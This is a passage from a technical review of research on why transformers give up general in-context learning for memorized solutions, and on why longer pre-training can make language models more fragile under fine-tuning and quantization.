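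Wider networks also specialized more. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the middle layers of their transformers, the specialized method took over at higher task diversity, and the fitted value of β, which sets the penalty for complexity, fell exponentially with width. Carroll and colleagues likewise found slightly higher thresholds in larger networks. But in Wen and colleagues' pre-training tests, larger models generalized more reliably at the same number of tokens. Extra capacity evidently helps whichever solution lacks it, such as a specialized solution that has to store a long list.

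### The dispute over high diversity

Wurgaft and colleagues say that they refute the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge. Their argument uses a relative distance, which is 0 when a network matches the general method and 1 when it matches the specialized one:

½ · (1 + (distance to general − distance to specialized) / distance between the two).

Suppose the two methods are 10 units apart, and a network is 6 units from the general method and 9 from the specialized one. Its relative distance is 0.35. Later it is 4 units from the general method and 6 from the specialized one, so it is closer to both, but its relative distance has risen to 0.40. Wurgaft and colleagues found this pattern over 100,000 steps in linear regression with 256 and 512 tasks. They think the distance to the general method would also start to grow, as it did with 64 tasks, if training went on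 long enough.

The measurement is sound, but it doesn't contradict the result of Raventós and colleagues, who measured absolute distance. Absolute distance matters more to anyone who wants to use the network on new tasks, because a network that keeps approaching ridge keeps improving on them. The task lists were also much shorter. Raventós and colleagues put the threshold of even their small network above 2,048 tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues counted a network as past the threshold if it still generalized after 100,000 steps, so a network that was switching slowly would also count.

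Their longest runs are better evidence that a general solution that looks stable can still fade. They trained on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million, shrinking the step size over time, to see whether the general solution would fade at higher diversity. The last two switches they observed came later than the formula predicted. The switches support eventual specialization at these diversities, but their timing suggests that the formula underestimates how long a general solution can last.

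### Why the general solution often stays

The simplest explanation for networks that show no sign of leaving the general solution is that they weren't trained long enough, and the formula for N* shows how easily that could be true. Carroll and colleagues doubt this explanation for their own networks, because those near the threshold reached their lowest loss on new tasks long before training ended. But a slow decline would produce the same pattern, so this observation doesn't rule out too little training.

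Another possibility is that the network cannot represent the specialized solution well enough for it to have a lower loss than the general one. The network probably has enough capacity to store the tasks, since 362 tasks with eight coefficients each come to 2,896 numbers, and Carroll and colleagues' network has 2.65 million parameters. But it also has to find the right tasks from a few noisy examples, which may be much harder.

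*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for a capacity limit. Its two-layer transformers learned to continue sequences from K different Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The general solution looks up what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. The specialized one identifies the chain and retrieves its stored probabilities. Cutting connections inside the networks one at a time showed that different circuits carry out the two solutions.

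They found two thresholds. Below the lower one, the specialized circuit forms first and the network never reaches the best general solution. Between the two, the general solution appears and later gives way, and its lifetime grows roughly as

1/(K₂* − K)²

where K₂* is the upper threshold. Going from 20% below the upper threshold to 10% below it makes the general solution last 4 times as long, and at 1% below it lasts 400 times as long. Above K₂*, Gibson and colleagues hypothesize, it stays indefinitely. Their analysis suggests that beyond this point the network cannot reliably store and retrieve any of the chains, as opposed to learning some and missing the rest.

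The two accounts, which share an author (Reddy), differ on this point. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula gives a finite N* for every finite list, although N* can become too large to observe, while in Gibson and colleagues' formula the lifetime becomes infinite at a finite number of chains. No experiment can show that a solution lasts forever, but the formulas predict different lifetimes just below K₂*, so they could be compared there on the same networks.

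A capacity limit explains some results from linear regression less well. When Raventós and colleagues widened their large network, its threshold did not rise. They also tested whether their networks were just storing the tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task in the specialized predictor with a small cloud of similar tasks, but even with the best cloud size, this predictor did worse on new tasks than the trained network. A network that can't store its tasks exactly must therefore be doing something better than storing them imprecisely.

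The training procedure could also keep a network from reaching the specialized method. With a constant step size, Wurgaft and colleagues' networks often stopped partway. A shrinking step size sometimes removed this plateau, but the effect was fragile. In linear regression, the effect appeared when the step size took 500 steps to reach its maximum and mostly disappeared when it took 5,000. Carroll and colleagues suggest that networks may also lose the ability to change. They cite earlier work in which many weights in a similar transformer collapsed to zero late in training, at roughly the stage when networks near their threshold would have had to switch.

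*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) shows that transience does not require competing circuits. The paper studies kernel regression, which cannot form circuits because it predicts by comparing a new prompt with the training prompts through a fixed measure of similarity. As the number of training prompts grows, kernel regression learns the specialized predictor in stages, from simple polynomial terms to more complex ones. It first learns the average training task. Once it has learned the terms up to degree three, it is close to ridge regression. The higher terms then pull its estimates toward the nearest training task, and the error on new tasks rises again.

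On this account, the general solution is an unfinished version of the specialized one. Turnbull and Simon derived this without fitting anything to training curves, and their calculations matched experiments with up to 50,000 prompts. They extended the theoretical curves to a trillion prompts. Kernel regression always specializes given enough prompts. This is compatible with a capacity limit in transformers, because a kernel method keeps all of its training prompts and has no fixed number of parameters.

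Their theory also implies that task diversity depends on how the tasks are distributed, not just on how many there are. Ridge depends on the average and spread of the tasks, and the specialized predictor differs from it only through finer features of the list, such as lopsidedness or clusters, which a bell curve lacks. When Turnbull and Simon removed these features from the task list but kept the number of tasks the same, transformers specialized much later. Long random lists may therefore protect the general solution mainly because they resemble a bell curve more closely, which also makes the loss gap smaller.

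*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar split between low and high diversity in a simplified model whose whole training path can be described by equations. The training loss fell steadily in every case, but the test loss rose during training with 10 training prompts and fell steadily with 100.

It is hard to say which side of such a threshold a language model would be on. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to divide web text into tasks and count them. If Turnbull and Simon are right, even a count would not be enough, because two collections with the same number of tasks can differ greatly in how much a network gains by specializing in them.

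## Whether learning from context survives long training

In linear regression, even the specialized method uses the examples in the prompt to pick a task from its stored list. A network can also ignore the examples and answer from associations stored in its weights during training, which researchers call in-weights learning. This works only for associations that appeared in training, while in-context learning also works for new ones. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers for a very long time on a task that either strategy can solve.

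### A task with two solutions

The task used 20 drawings of each of 1,600 handwritten characters, and every character had a fixed label. The network received eight labelled images and had to label a ninth, the query. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query, and another three all showed one other character as a distraction. The network could find the matching images and copy their label, or it could memorize each character's label and ignore the examples.

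Two tests distinguish these strategies. In the test of in-context learning, the eight images show two characters whose labels have been randomly replaced by 0 and 1, so memorized labels are useless and guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the test of in-weights learning, none of the eight images shows the query's character, so the model can't copy its label from them.

Accuracy on the in-context test rose, peaked and then gradually declined, while the training loss kept falling and accuracy on the in-weights test slowly increased. A 2022 study by Stephanie Chan's group used the same setting but ended after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. In the 2022 study, in-context learning did fade when some training sequences contained no match for the query, but those sequences can't be answered by copying. In the 2023 experiments, copying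 could answer every training question, yet the networks still came to use it less.

Repeated sequences can't explain the decline, because a run used at most 1.6 billion of more than 10²⁷ possible sequences. But the 32,000 drawings did recur, and each served as the query about 50,000 times. As with the fixed task lists in linear regression, the prompts were new but built from a limited set of things to memorize.

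### What speeds up or slows the decline

With more characters, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly. More drawings per character also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. Making some characters much more common than others, as some words are in natural language, greatly delayed the peak and slowed the decline when frequency was inversely proportional to rank. With a more extreme skew, in-context learning never appeared.

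The best remedy was L2 regularization, which penalizes the squared size of the weights. At moderate strengths it stopped the decline for as long as Singh and colleagues trained the networks, but the networks then did little in-weights learning. They conclude that copying needs smaller weights than memorizing, which is also why weight decay favors the general solution in grokking. Penalizing only the MLP layers, which process each position separately and seem to store facts, helped, but penalizing only the attention layers, which move information between positions, didn't.

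The ability to learn from context did not last longer in deeper networks. In wider ones, it peaked higher and declined more slowly. When the researchers trained on data that only one strategy could solve, extra width consistently helped memorizing but not copying, so they attribute the slower decline to weaker competition for space inside the network. In linear regression, however, wider networks specialized more, so width does not seem to have a fixed effect on which solution lasts.

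### The strategy that replaces copying

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline in a network small enough to analyze in detail. The network had two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each prompt contained two labelled images and a query, drawn from 12,800 characters.

The final network had memorized which label belongs to each character, but it could use this knowledge only to choose between the labels in the prompt. The paper calls this late strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. When the right label was missing from the prompt, the network gave it only 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% for guessing. When the right label was present but attached to the wrong image, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time.

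Another test swapped the two labels in the prompt. A network that copies from the prompt would give the swapped label, while one that uses the hybrid strategy would give the label from training. The network gave the swapped label early in training and the memorized one later.

Both strategies use the second layer to find the right label in the prompt and copy it to the output, but they use the first layer differently. During in-context learning, the first layer attaches information about each image to the label that follows, so the second layer can find a label whose image resembles the query. Later, the first layer attends to the label itself, and the second layer matches the query to the label directly. To check this, Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints. This barely changed the behavior of any checkpoint after the initial phase of training. Fixing the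 first layer at a given checkpoint kept the network's strategy the same from then on.

This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appears at all if it later disappears. On data that only copying could solve, a new network got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the finished second layer from a network that had ended with the hybrid strategy. Second layers from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Once the hybrid was fully formed, further training on the original task never brought in-context learning back.

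### When in-context learning persists

The 2025 paper summarizes the cooperation and competition in a toy model, which minimizes

(E₁ + μ)·E₂ + α·|a|²·|d|²

Here E₁ is the error of copying and E₂ the error of the hybrid. The vector a represents the part of the first layer that only copying needs, and d represents the part that only the hybrid needs. Both errors also depend on other vectors that the two strategies share. The last term penalizes keeping a and d at once, and d has more entries, so the hybrid develops more slowly.

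If μ is zero, perfect copying brings the first term to zero, so nothing pushes training toward the hybrid. If μ is positive, perfect copying leaves a loss of μ·E₂, so the hybrid keeps improving, and as d grows, the last term shrinks a back to zero.

In-context learning should persist if it develops faster than the hybrid and ends up fitting the data just as well. Singh and colleagues suspected that copying fits worse because it has to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, while the hybrid matches it to a fixed label. They changed the training data so that the matching image in the prompt was identical to the query. In-context learning then persisted in the small network, and it showed no sign of declining throughout training in the 12-layer network from the 2023 experiments.

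The loss-complexity tradeoff leads to the same prediction if copying is the simpler solution. The exact-match experiment is good evidence that fit matters, because it removed copying's likely disadvantage without changing the number of drawings to memorize.

### Differences in learning speed

The tradeoff compares finished solutions, but a network may never reach the one the tradeoff favors. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, explain in-context learning by how fast copying and memorization develop. Their network receives 100 labelled items and a query that exactly matches one of them. In their simplified model, an attention head copies the matching item's label, an MLP memorizes labels, and the network adds their outputs. Whichever part reduces the loss first leaves the other little error to learn from. If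 the MLP memorizes everything before copying starts improving quickly, the network never learns to copy.

Copying took over when the training set had more than about 10,000 items. The MLP could memorize considerably more than that, so limited capacity doesn't explain the threshold. The theory also predicted that the threshold grows as the number of examples in the prompt raised to the power 1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41.

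After copying has formed, the model's loss is approximately

c·e^(−w) + λw²/2

where w is the strength of copying, λ is the penalty on w, and c falls from about 1 toward 0 as the MLP memorizes. The loss is lowest where w·e^w = c/λ. With λ = 0.001, the best w is about 5.2 when c is 1, 1.7 when c is 0.01, and 0.09 when c is 0.0001. On a new item, copying alone would then give the right label a probability of 99.5%, 85% and 52%. Without the penalty, w keeps growing and in-context learning doesn't fade.

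This seems to contradict the 2023 experiments, where in-context learning faded without a penalty and a penalty on all the weights preserved it. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that an overall penalty affects the different parts of a larger network in ways that are hard to separate. The exact-match result could also explain part of the conflict. Nguyen and Reddy's queries were exact copies of items in the prompt, so copying fit the data as well as any alternative, and only an uneven penalty could make it fade.

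Gibson and colleagues later tested the role of speed in their networks trained on Markov chains. Slowing only the circuit for the general solution, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the number of chains needed for that solution to form, from about 94. Helping the network memorize, by giving it the identity of the current chain, raised the number tenfold. The general solution still gave way eventually when the number of chains was below their upper threshold of about 7,000. On this evidence, speed determines whether a general solution appears, but its survival depends on fit and capacity.

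### Choosing the predictor with the lower error

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, model the network as two predictors and a gate that learns, separately for each input, which one has the lower error. The in-weights predictor improves as examples of that input accumulate. With C possible labels and N examples of the input, its excess loss is about

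(C − 1)/2 · log N / N

or 0.21 for 10 labels and 100 examples, and 0.004 for 10,000 examples. The in-context predictor doesn't improve beyond a certain point, because its attention is never perfectly sharp and some weight goes to irrelevant labels. For a prompt with eight labels, half of them irrelevant, the paper's formula with its example settings gives a loss of at least 0.13. The gate should therefore switch to memory well before 10,000 examples.

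In experiments with common and rare classes, transformers stopped using the prompt for common classes first, so for a while the same network used memory for common classes and the prompt for rare ones. Noisier inputs, which are harder to memorize, could keep in-context learning from fading.

One result contradicts the idea that a transformer loses in-context learning only when memorizing works better. With very noisy images of handwritten characters, a network trained only to memorize never beat one trained to use the prompt, but the ordinary transformer still lost in-context learning as the training set grew. Chan and colleagues call this case the most surprising.

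They also tested prompts that always contained the answer, so that both strategies could work perfectly. In-context learning declined on handwritten characters but persisted on artificial data, where the example in the prompt was identical to the query. This fits the exact-match explanation, but those prompts contained only one label, so the network could copy it without matching anything.

### Where the explanations disagree

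The gate has no term for complexity. It predicts that each input switches when the network has enough examples of it, so an input's frequency should matter more than the total length of training. The loss-complexity tradeoff, applied to two whole solutions, predicts one switch for all inputs. It could account for gradual switching with a series of intermediate solutions, but each would need its own loss and complexity.

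The speed account and the tradeoff account differ on the role of chance. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near the threshold with different random seeds, and each either learned copying fairly early or never did. The tradeoff account's Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on starting weights, so it can't predict which networks will learn copying. It also can't explain why a late strategy helps an earlier one form, whereas the shared second layer can.

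The effect of regularization can be reconciled with the tradeoff. In Bayesian learning, a fixed prior's influence shrinks relative to the data as examples accumulate, so it can only delay a switch to a better-fitting solution. But the L2 penalty in the 2023 experiments was part of the loss at every step, so its relative influence never shrank. If memorizing raises the penalty more than it reduces prediction error, in-context learning can persist indefinitely.

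None of the accounts based on particular circuits covers every case. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that general solutions also fade in the balls-and-urns task, where the network never forms induction heads (the attention heads that usually do the copying).

### Unseen words in models trained on natural text

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) looked for the same decline in models trained on ordinary text. They used checkpoints from three training runs of BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words. At each checkpoint, they trained a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's internal activations, then tested it on sentences such as "The dog is happy".

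To keep the model from relying on memorized words, the researchers replaced the noun and the adjective with random embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The position in the sentence still shows which word is the noun, as in "the gluck is wug". Accuracy on these sentences spiked early in pre-training and then fell to chance. The paper calls the lost ability structural in-context learning because it depends only on sentence structure. The researchers also found the same decline in Pythia-1.4B, a model that predicts the next token, as current chatbots do.

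The change was much slower with real words. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", the classifier's predictions depended increasingly on each word's usual part of speech and less on its position. A middle layer can use context, but its advantage over the embeddings alone also shrank, and it shrank faster for common words.

The fall to chance makes these results look like stronger evidence of a lost ability than they are. Embeddings change during training, so a random embedding becomes less and less like those the rest of the model has learned to process. The model may still be able to use position for real words. The advantage of context may also have shrunk only because the embeddings became more informative. The failure still matters in practice for tokens that rarely or never appeared in training. These tokens can cause bizarre answers even when a model only has to repeat them.

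In small networks trained on an artificial version of the task, in-context learning on unseen tokens disappeared under every word distribution tested, though it often survived on familiar tokens. L2 regularization did not prevent this loss, but active forgetting, which resets all the embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps, did. Because the network could no longer rely on what an embedding contained, it had to use the structure of the sentence, and it became almost perfect on unseen tokens.

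Resetting the embeddings also prevents the network from storing anything useful in them, so Anand and colleagues stopped the resets partway through training. When they timed this well, the network kept the structural rule for rare and unseen tokens and memorized the common ones. They also adapted the method to fine-tuning. For 2,000 steps, they replaced about 10% of the tokens given to GPT-2 large with random embeddings, restoring the original embeddings after each step. The model became much better at simple logical arguments containing an unseen token, whereas it remained poor at them after ordinary fine-tuning on the same text. They did not test either method in large-scale pre-training.

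### Why large language models keep the ability

Large language models still learn from their prompts after training on trillions of tokens. Wen and colleagues found in 2026 that models' use of the prompt can swing sharply between checkpoints, but on average it improved with more training. The small-network experiments suggest several reasons for this.

Natural text contains very many distinct items, most of them rare. Both properties delay the decline of in-context learning, and Singh and colleagues proposed in 2023 that this is why nobody had yet documented the decline in large models. Nguyen and Reddy add that with a sufficiently long tail of rare items, memorization never finishes, and the remaining loss still rewards copying from the context. New documents also often introduce a person or term that no earlier text mentioned, so the model can find the answer only in the prompt, whereas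 in the image task it could also memorize the answer.

Exact repetition may also help in-context learning persist. When a name recurs in a document, its tokens are usually identical, and this is the condition under which in-context learning persisted in the 2025 experiments. Exact repetition would better explain a lasting ability to copy than a lasting ability to label a new film review from a few examples, since the review only approximately matches the examples.

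High capacity could also protect in-context learning, if large models are above a threshold like the upper one that Gibson and colleagues found. But context doesn't help in many places in text, such as the start of a document, and Chan and colleagues note that these places favor in-weights learning. Nobody has shown which of these effects dominates in a large model. Finding out would take long pre-training runs that vary the share of rare items or exact repetitions and track in-context learning throughout.

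Fine-tuning can weaken the use of context much faster. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on where eight people live. They then told both the original and fine-tuned models in the prompt that each person lived in an invented city, Kjheergg, and asked where the person lived. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, gave the memorized city twice and produced a garbled name twice. When the prompt named Toronto instead, the fine-tuned model almost always answered "Toronto".

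## Whether long pre-training makes models harder to adapt

Fine-tuning on a few facts weakened Gemini Nano's use of its prompt. How much a model loses in fine-tuning also seems to depend on how long it was pre-trained. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Past a certain point, more pre-training still improved the base model (the model before fine-tuning) but made the fine-tuned model worse. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

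### A better base model and a worse tuned one

The main experiment used Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations for training assistants. For each checkpoint, the researchers picked the step size (learning rate) that worked best on the fine-tuning task and averaged the results of three runs.

The base model's benchmark scores rose throughout pre-training. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one at 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about as well as one at 1.5 trillion, so the second half of pre-training did not improve the fine-tuned model on these tests.

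When models were fine-tuned on images, their scores on image tasks kept rising with more pre-training, but they lost more of their ability on text benchmarks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the loss was large enough that the tuned model scored lower after longer pre-training.

These declines are small and come from one pre-training run, in which later checkpoints also had smaller step sizes. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the step size to zero by the end of every run. Longer pre-training again made the models easier to damage.

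### Why the curve turns upward

Springer and colleagues found that adding noise of a fixed size to a model's weights did steadily more damage as the number of pre-training tokens increased. They call this progressive sensitivity.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a study that shares several authors with the first, give a formula for the damage. If Δ is a small change to the weights, the pre-training loss rises by about

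½ · |Δ|² · κ

where |Δ| is the size of the change and κ is the curvature, or how steeply the loss bends upward in the direction of the change. The slope itself hardly matters, because long training has brought it close to zero. Researchers call a model with high curvature sharp. In models with 60 million parameters, the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning rose with the number of pre-training tokens. The formula usually overestimated the damage, especially after long pre-training, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

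Suppose that each doubling of the tokens improves the base model by less than the last one did, while the damage from a fixed change doubles. With invented numbers:

| Pre-training tokens | Base loss | Damage from a fixed change | Loss after the change | Loss after a change half as large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 3.40 | 0.02 | 3.42 | 3.405 |
| 2× | 3.20 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 3.21 |
| 4× | 3.08 | 0.08 | 3.16 | 3.10 |
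| 8× | 3.01 | 0.16 | 3.17 | 3.05 |
| 16× | 2.96 | 0.32 | 3.28 | 3.04 |

The base loss falls with each row of the table, but the loss after the change falls at first, then starts to rise between 4× and 8×, where the damage grows by 0.08 and the base loss falls by only 0.07. A change half as large does a quarter of the damage, and the loss after it is still falling at 16×. Springer and colleagues found the same relationship in their small models, where more noise or a larger fine-tuning step size made the loss start rising at a lower token count.

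### A proof for linear networks

They also proved that this happens in a network simple enough to analyze exactly. The network multiplies its input by two d × d matrices in turn and learns to match a single fixed matrix. That fixed matrix combines d independent features with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d (its singular values). If the weights start very small, the network learns the features one at a time, strongest first.

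Learning feature n lowers the loss by σₙ². If someone then adds independent noise with variance γ² to every weight, the learned feature also adds 2dγ²σₙ to the expected loss. It therefore helps the noisy network only if

σₙ > 2dγ².

If the right side is 1, a feature of strength 4 brings a gain of 16 and a harm of 4, while a feature of strength 0.5 brings a gain of 0.25 and a harm of 0.5. Since the strengths keep falling, every feature after the turning point does net harm.

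Let τₙ be the strength of feature n that the new task requires. A feature that pre-training never reached stays at zero during fine-tuning, leaving an error of σₙ² on the old task. A learned feature moves to τₙ, leaving an error of (τₙ − σₙ)². Having learned the feature therefore increases the error on the old task if τₙ is more than twice σₙ. The theorem shows that, without a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights, the decline is inevitable if the new task requires the later features sufficiently more strongly than the old task did. A penalty delays the decline but makes the network learn the new task less well.

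The proof assumes that both tasks use the same features and differ only in how strong each feature is. It also assumes inputs drawn from a normal distribution, tiny starting weights, and fine-tuning with small steps and large batches. Nobody knows how closely language models fit these assumptions. The theorem still shows that fragility can come from ordinary, successful learning.

### Fragility without shortcuts

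The linear network has no shortcuts to learn. The features it learns later are correct parts of the task, and learning them improves the base model. Growing sensitivity to weight changes is therefore not evidence that a model has replaced general rules with specialized ones.

The base OLMo-1B's rising benchmark scores also give no sign of specialization, but they can't rule out some of it because such benchmarks don't separate general rules from shortcuts. The noise experiment also shows that damage grows even without a new task for a specialized model to struggle with.

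Fragility also differs from complexity as the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures it. If the loss is c·w², the same change to w from its minimum raises the loss more when c is larger, but the LLC is one half for any positive c. A model can therefore become more fragile without moving to a more complex solution, so the loss-complexity tradeoff doesn't directly predict progressive sensitivity.

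Fragility probably doesn't explain the large gap Wen and colleagues found between two Olmo 3 checkpoints, since the later one was trained on only 9% more tokens and sensitivity seems to grow gradually.

### Taking smaller steps in fine-tuning

If long pre-training makes every change to the weights more harmful, developers can compensate by making smaller changes. Whether this works depends on how fast the best step size for the new task shrinks as pre-training gets longer. If it shrinks quickly, both old and new abilities keep improving. If it shrinks slowly, performance on the new task may still improve while old abilities decline. If it doesn't shrink at all, both eventually get worse.

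Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models with 30 million parameters on six tasks and chose the best step size for each. With long enough pre-training, the loss on web text got worse after fine-tuning on four of the tasks, including mathematics and code. On two of the six, the loss on the new task itself got worse. A step size below the best one can delay the damage to old abilities, but the model then learns less of the new task.

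Long pre-training may harm later adaptation less than it appears to. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at several step sizes and compared them at the same training loss on the fine-tuning data. The models that took smaller steps kept more of their general abilities, and their internal representations changed less. The comparison matched the models only on training loss, so it doesn't show whether they did equally well on new examples of the task.

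### The step size at the end of pre-training

Rofin and colleagues attribute the growing fragility mainly to developers reducing the step size at the end of pre-training to get the lowest possible loss. In plain gradient descent, a step of size η along a direction with curvature κ multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηκ. If κ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots so far that the distance grows. Training therefore tends to keep the curvature at or below about 2/η, and cutting the step size to a tenth raises this limit tenfold. Developers train language models with other optimizers, for which no one has proved the same rule.

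The timing fits this account well. The step size was constant for most of the pre-training of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion). Both models' estimated sharpness stayed flat during that period and rose steeply when the step size began to fall. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints, forgetting jumped at the same point in pre-training. They call the evidence convincing but say it technically can't establish cause.

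Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model takes less memory to run, provides another test because it changes the weights without further training. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that quantization does more damage to models trained on more data, though it does less damage to larger models trained on the same amount. Past some point, more pre-training made the quantized model worse.

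Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that the amount of data is the main cause of quantization error. They examined open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the error rose early, stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens, and spiked when the step size fell. They then trained a 160-million-parameter model with a constant step size and a short decay at the end. The error after the decay was about the same whether training lasted 10 billion or 100 billion tokens. When the step size instead fell gradually over the whole run, the error depended on how long training lasted.

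I think the step size explains much of the effect but not all of it. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' model was trained on at most about 625 tokens per parameter. Watts and colleagues also used a constant step size with a short decay, but trained a 60-million-parameter model on up to 3,200 tokens per parameter. Quantization damaged that model most after the longest training. In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' own 70-million-parameter model, the damage still grew with more data under the constant-then-decay schedule, but more slowly. The amount of data may matter mainly when it is very large relative to the model's size.

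Skipping the decay altogether has a measurable benefit. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared a constant step size with the usual schedules and tried many fine-tuning step sizes for each model. The table gives the difference in average benchmark score between the model without decay and the best of the models with it:

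| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |

The ranking reverses in every row, but the gains after fine-tuning are about a point or less. The experiment compares schedules at the same number of tokens, so it doesn't show whether removing decay would prevent the effect of longer pre-training.

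### Slower learning of new material

Progressive sensitivity concerns how much a model forgets when its weights change, whereas loss of plasticity is a decline in its ability to learn something new with a fixed amount of further training. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested for this decline in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, using models with 5 to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. They trained the models on eight languages in rotation, switching language every 5 billion tokens. At intervals, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how fast its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

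At first, more training on other languages helped the models learn Vietnamese. With further training, they learned it more slowly, and this slowdown began sooner in smaller models. The learning rate was constant after a short warm-up in each block, so the learning-rate decay at the end of ordinary pre-training can't explain the slowdown.

Three of the smaller models also eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly when trained on a fixed mixture of all eight languages, so the slowdown doesn't require changing languages either. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages rotated. The fixed-mixture runs are better evidence about longer training on one distribution than the rotating ones, but the models were tiny, the amount of data was extreme, and the effect was small.

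Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count Springer and colleagues' result as plasticity loss, whereas Rofin and colleagues describe models as more plastic after long pre-training because they learn new features and lose old ones more readily. The two groups measured different things. A sharp model could change a lot in the first steps of fine-tuning and still be slow to learn a whole language over billions of tokens. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same checkpoints.

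The cause of the slower learning is also unclear. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tracked the size of the weights, the share of nearly inactive units, and attention heads that attended to almost everything or almost nothing. Changes in these measures did not consistently coincide with the start of the decline.

### Larger models and current practice

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, partly replicated the original finding. They trained models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and a complete step-size schedule for each token budget, then continued with mathematical text, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Gains from more pre-training became small at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. These are some results for the 1-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning, as percentages of problems solved:

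| Pre-training tokens | Mathematics, one attempt | Other reasoning, one attempt | Other reasoning, at least once in 16 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 billion | 18.0 | 27.5 | 65.3 |
| 160 billion | 17.5 | 28.2 | 64.9 |
| 320 billion | 20.1 | 28.3 | 62.6 |

Only the last column declines, which is better evidence of diminishing returns than of a general loss of adaptability. However, 320 tokens per parameter is far below the roughly 2,300 at which OLMo-1B did best.

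Springer and colleagues found no decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so the result doesn't show that larger models are immune. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate when plasticity loss begins with the formula

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters outside the embeddings and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the size of the model delays the start by a factor of about 1.8. For 1 billion parameters, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion it gives about 9 trillion. Both figures are consistent with the OLMo results. The agreement could be a coincidence, because the formula comes from rotating languages, a different measure of adaptability, and models at most a third the size of OLMo-1B.

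If the formula holds at larger sizes, some models in use today are past the point where the decline begins. It puts that point at about 10 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion. For 3 billion parameters it gives about 4.5 trillion, and SmolLM3 was trained on 11 trillion. Models this small are usually fine-tuned and often quantized before release. They remain useful after both, so any harm is partial. Still, some of the last trillions of tokens could improve the base model without improving the released model.

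Developers can reduce the fragility without shortening pre-training. Watts and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimization, which shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation in each step, so they used it only for a last stage of 50 billion tokens, on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion. The base model's average score was 42.9, slightly below the 43.2 reached with the standard method. But it lost 31% less of its general ability after fine-tuning on mathematics and 40% less after quantization to 4 bits. The method showed no such benefit after fine-tuning on text about music.

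Stronger weight decay during pre-training can also make models easier to adapt. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with 140 tokens per parameter. The usual weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, so choosing the setting by base loss alone would have produced a less adaptable model.

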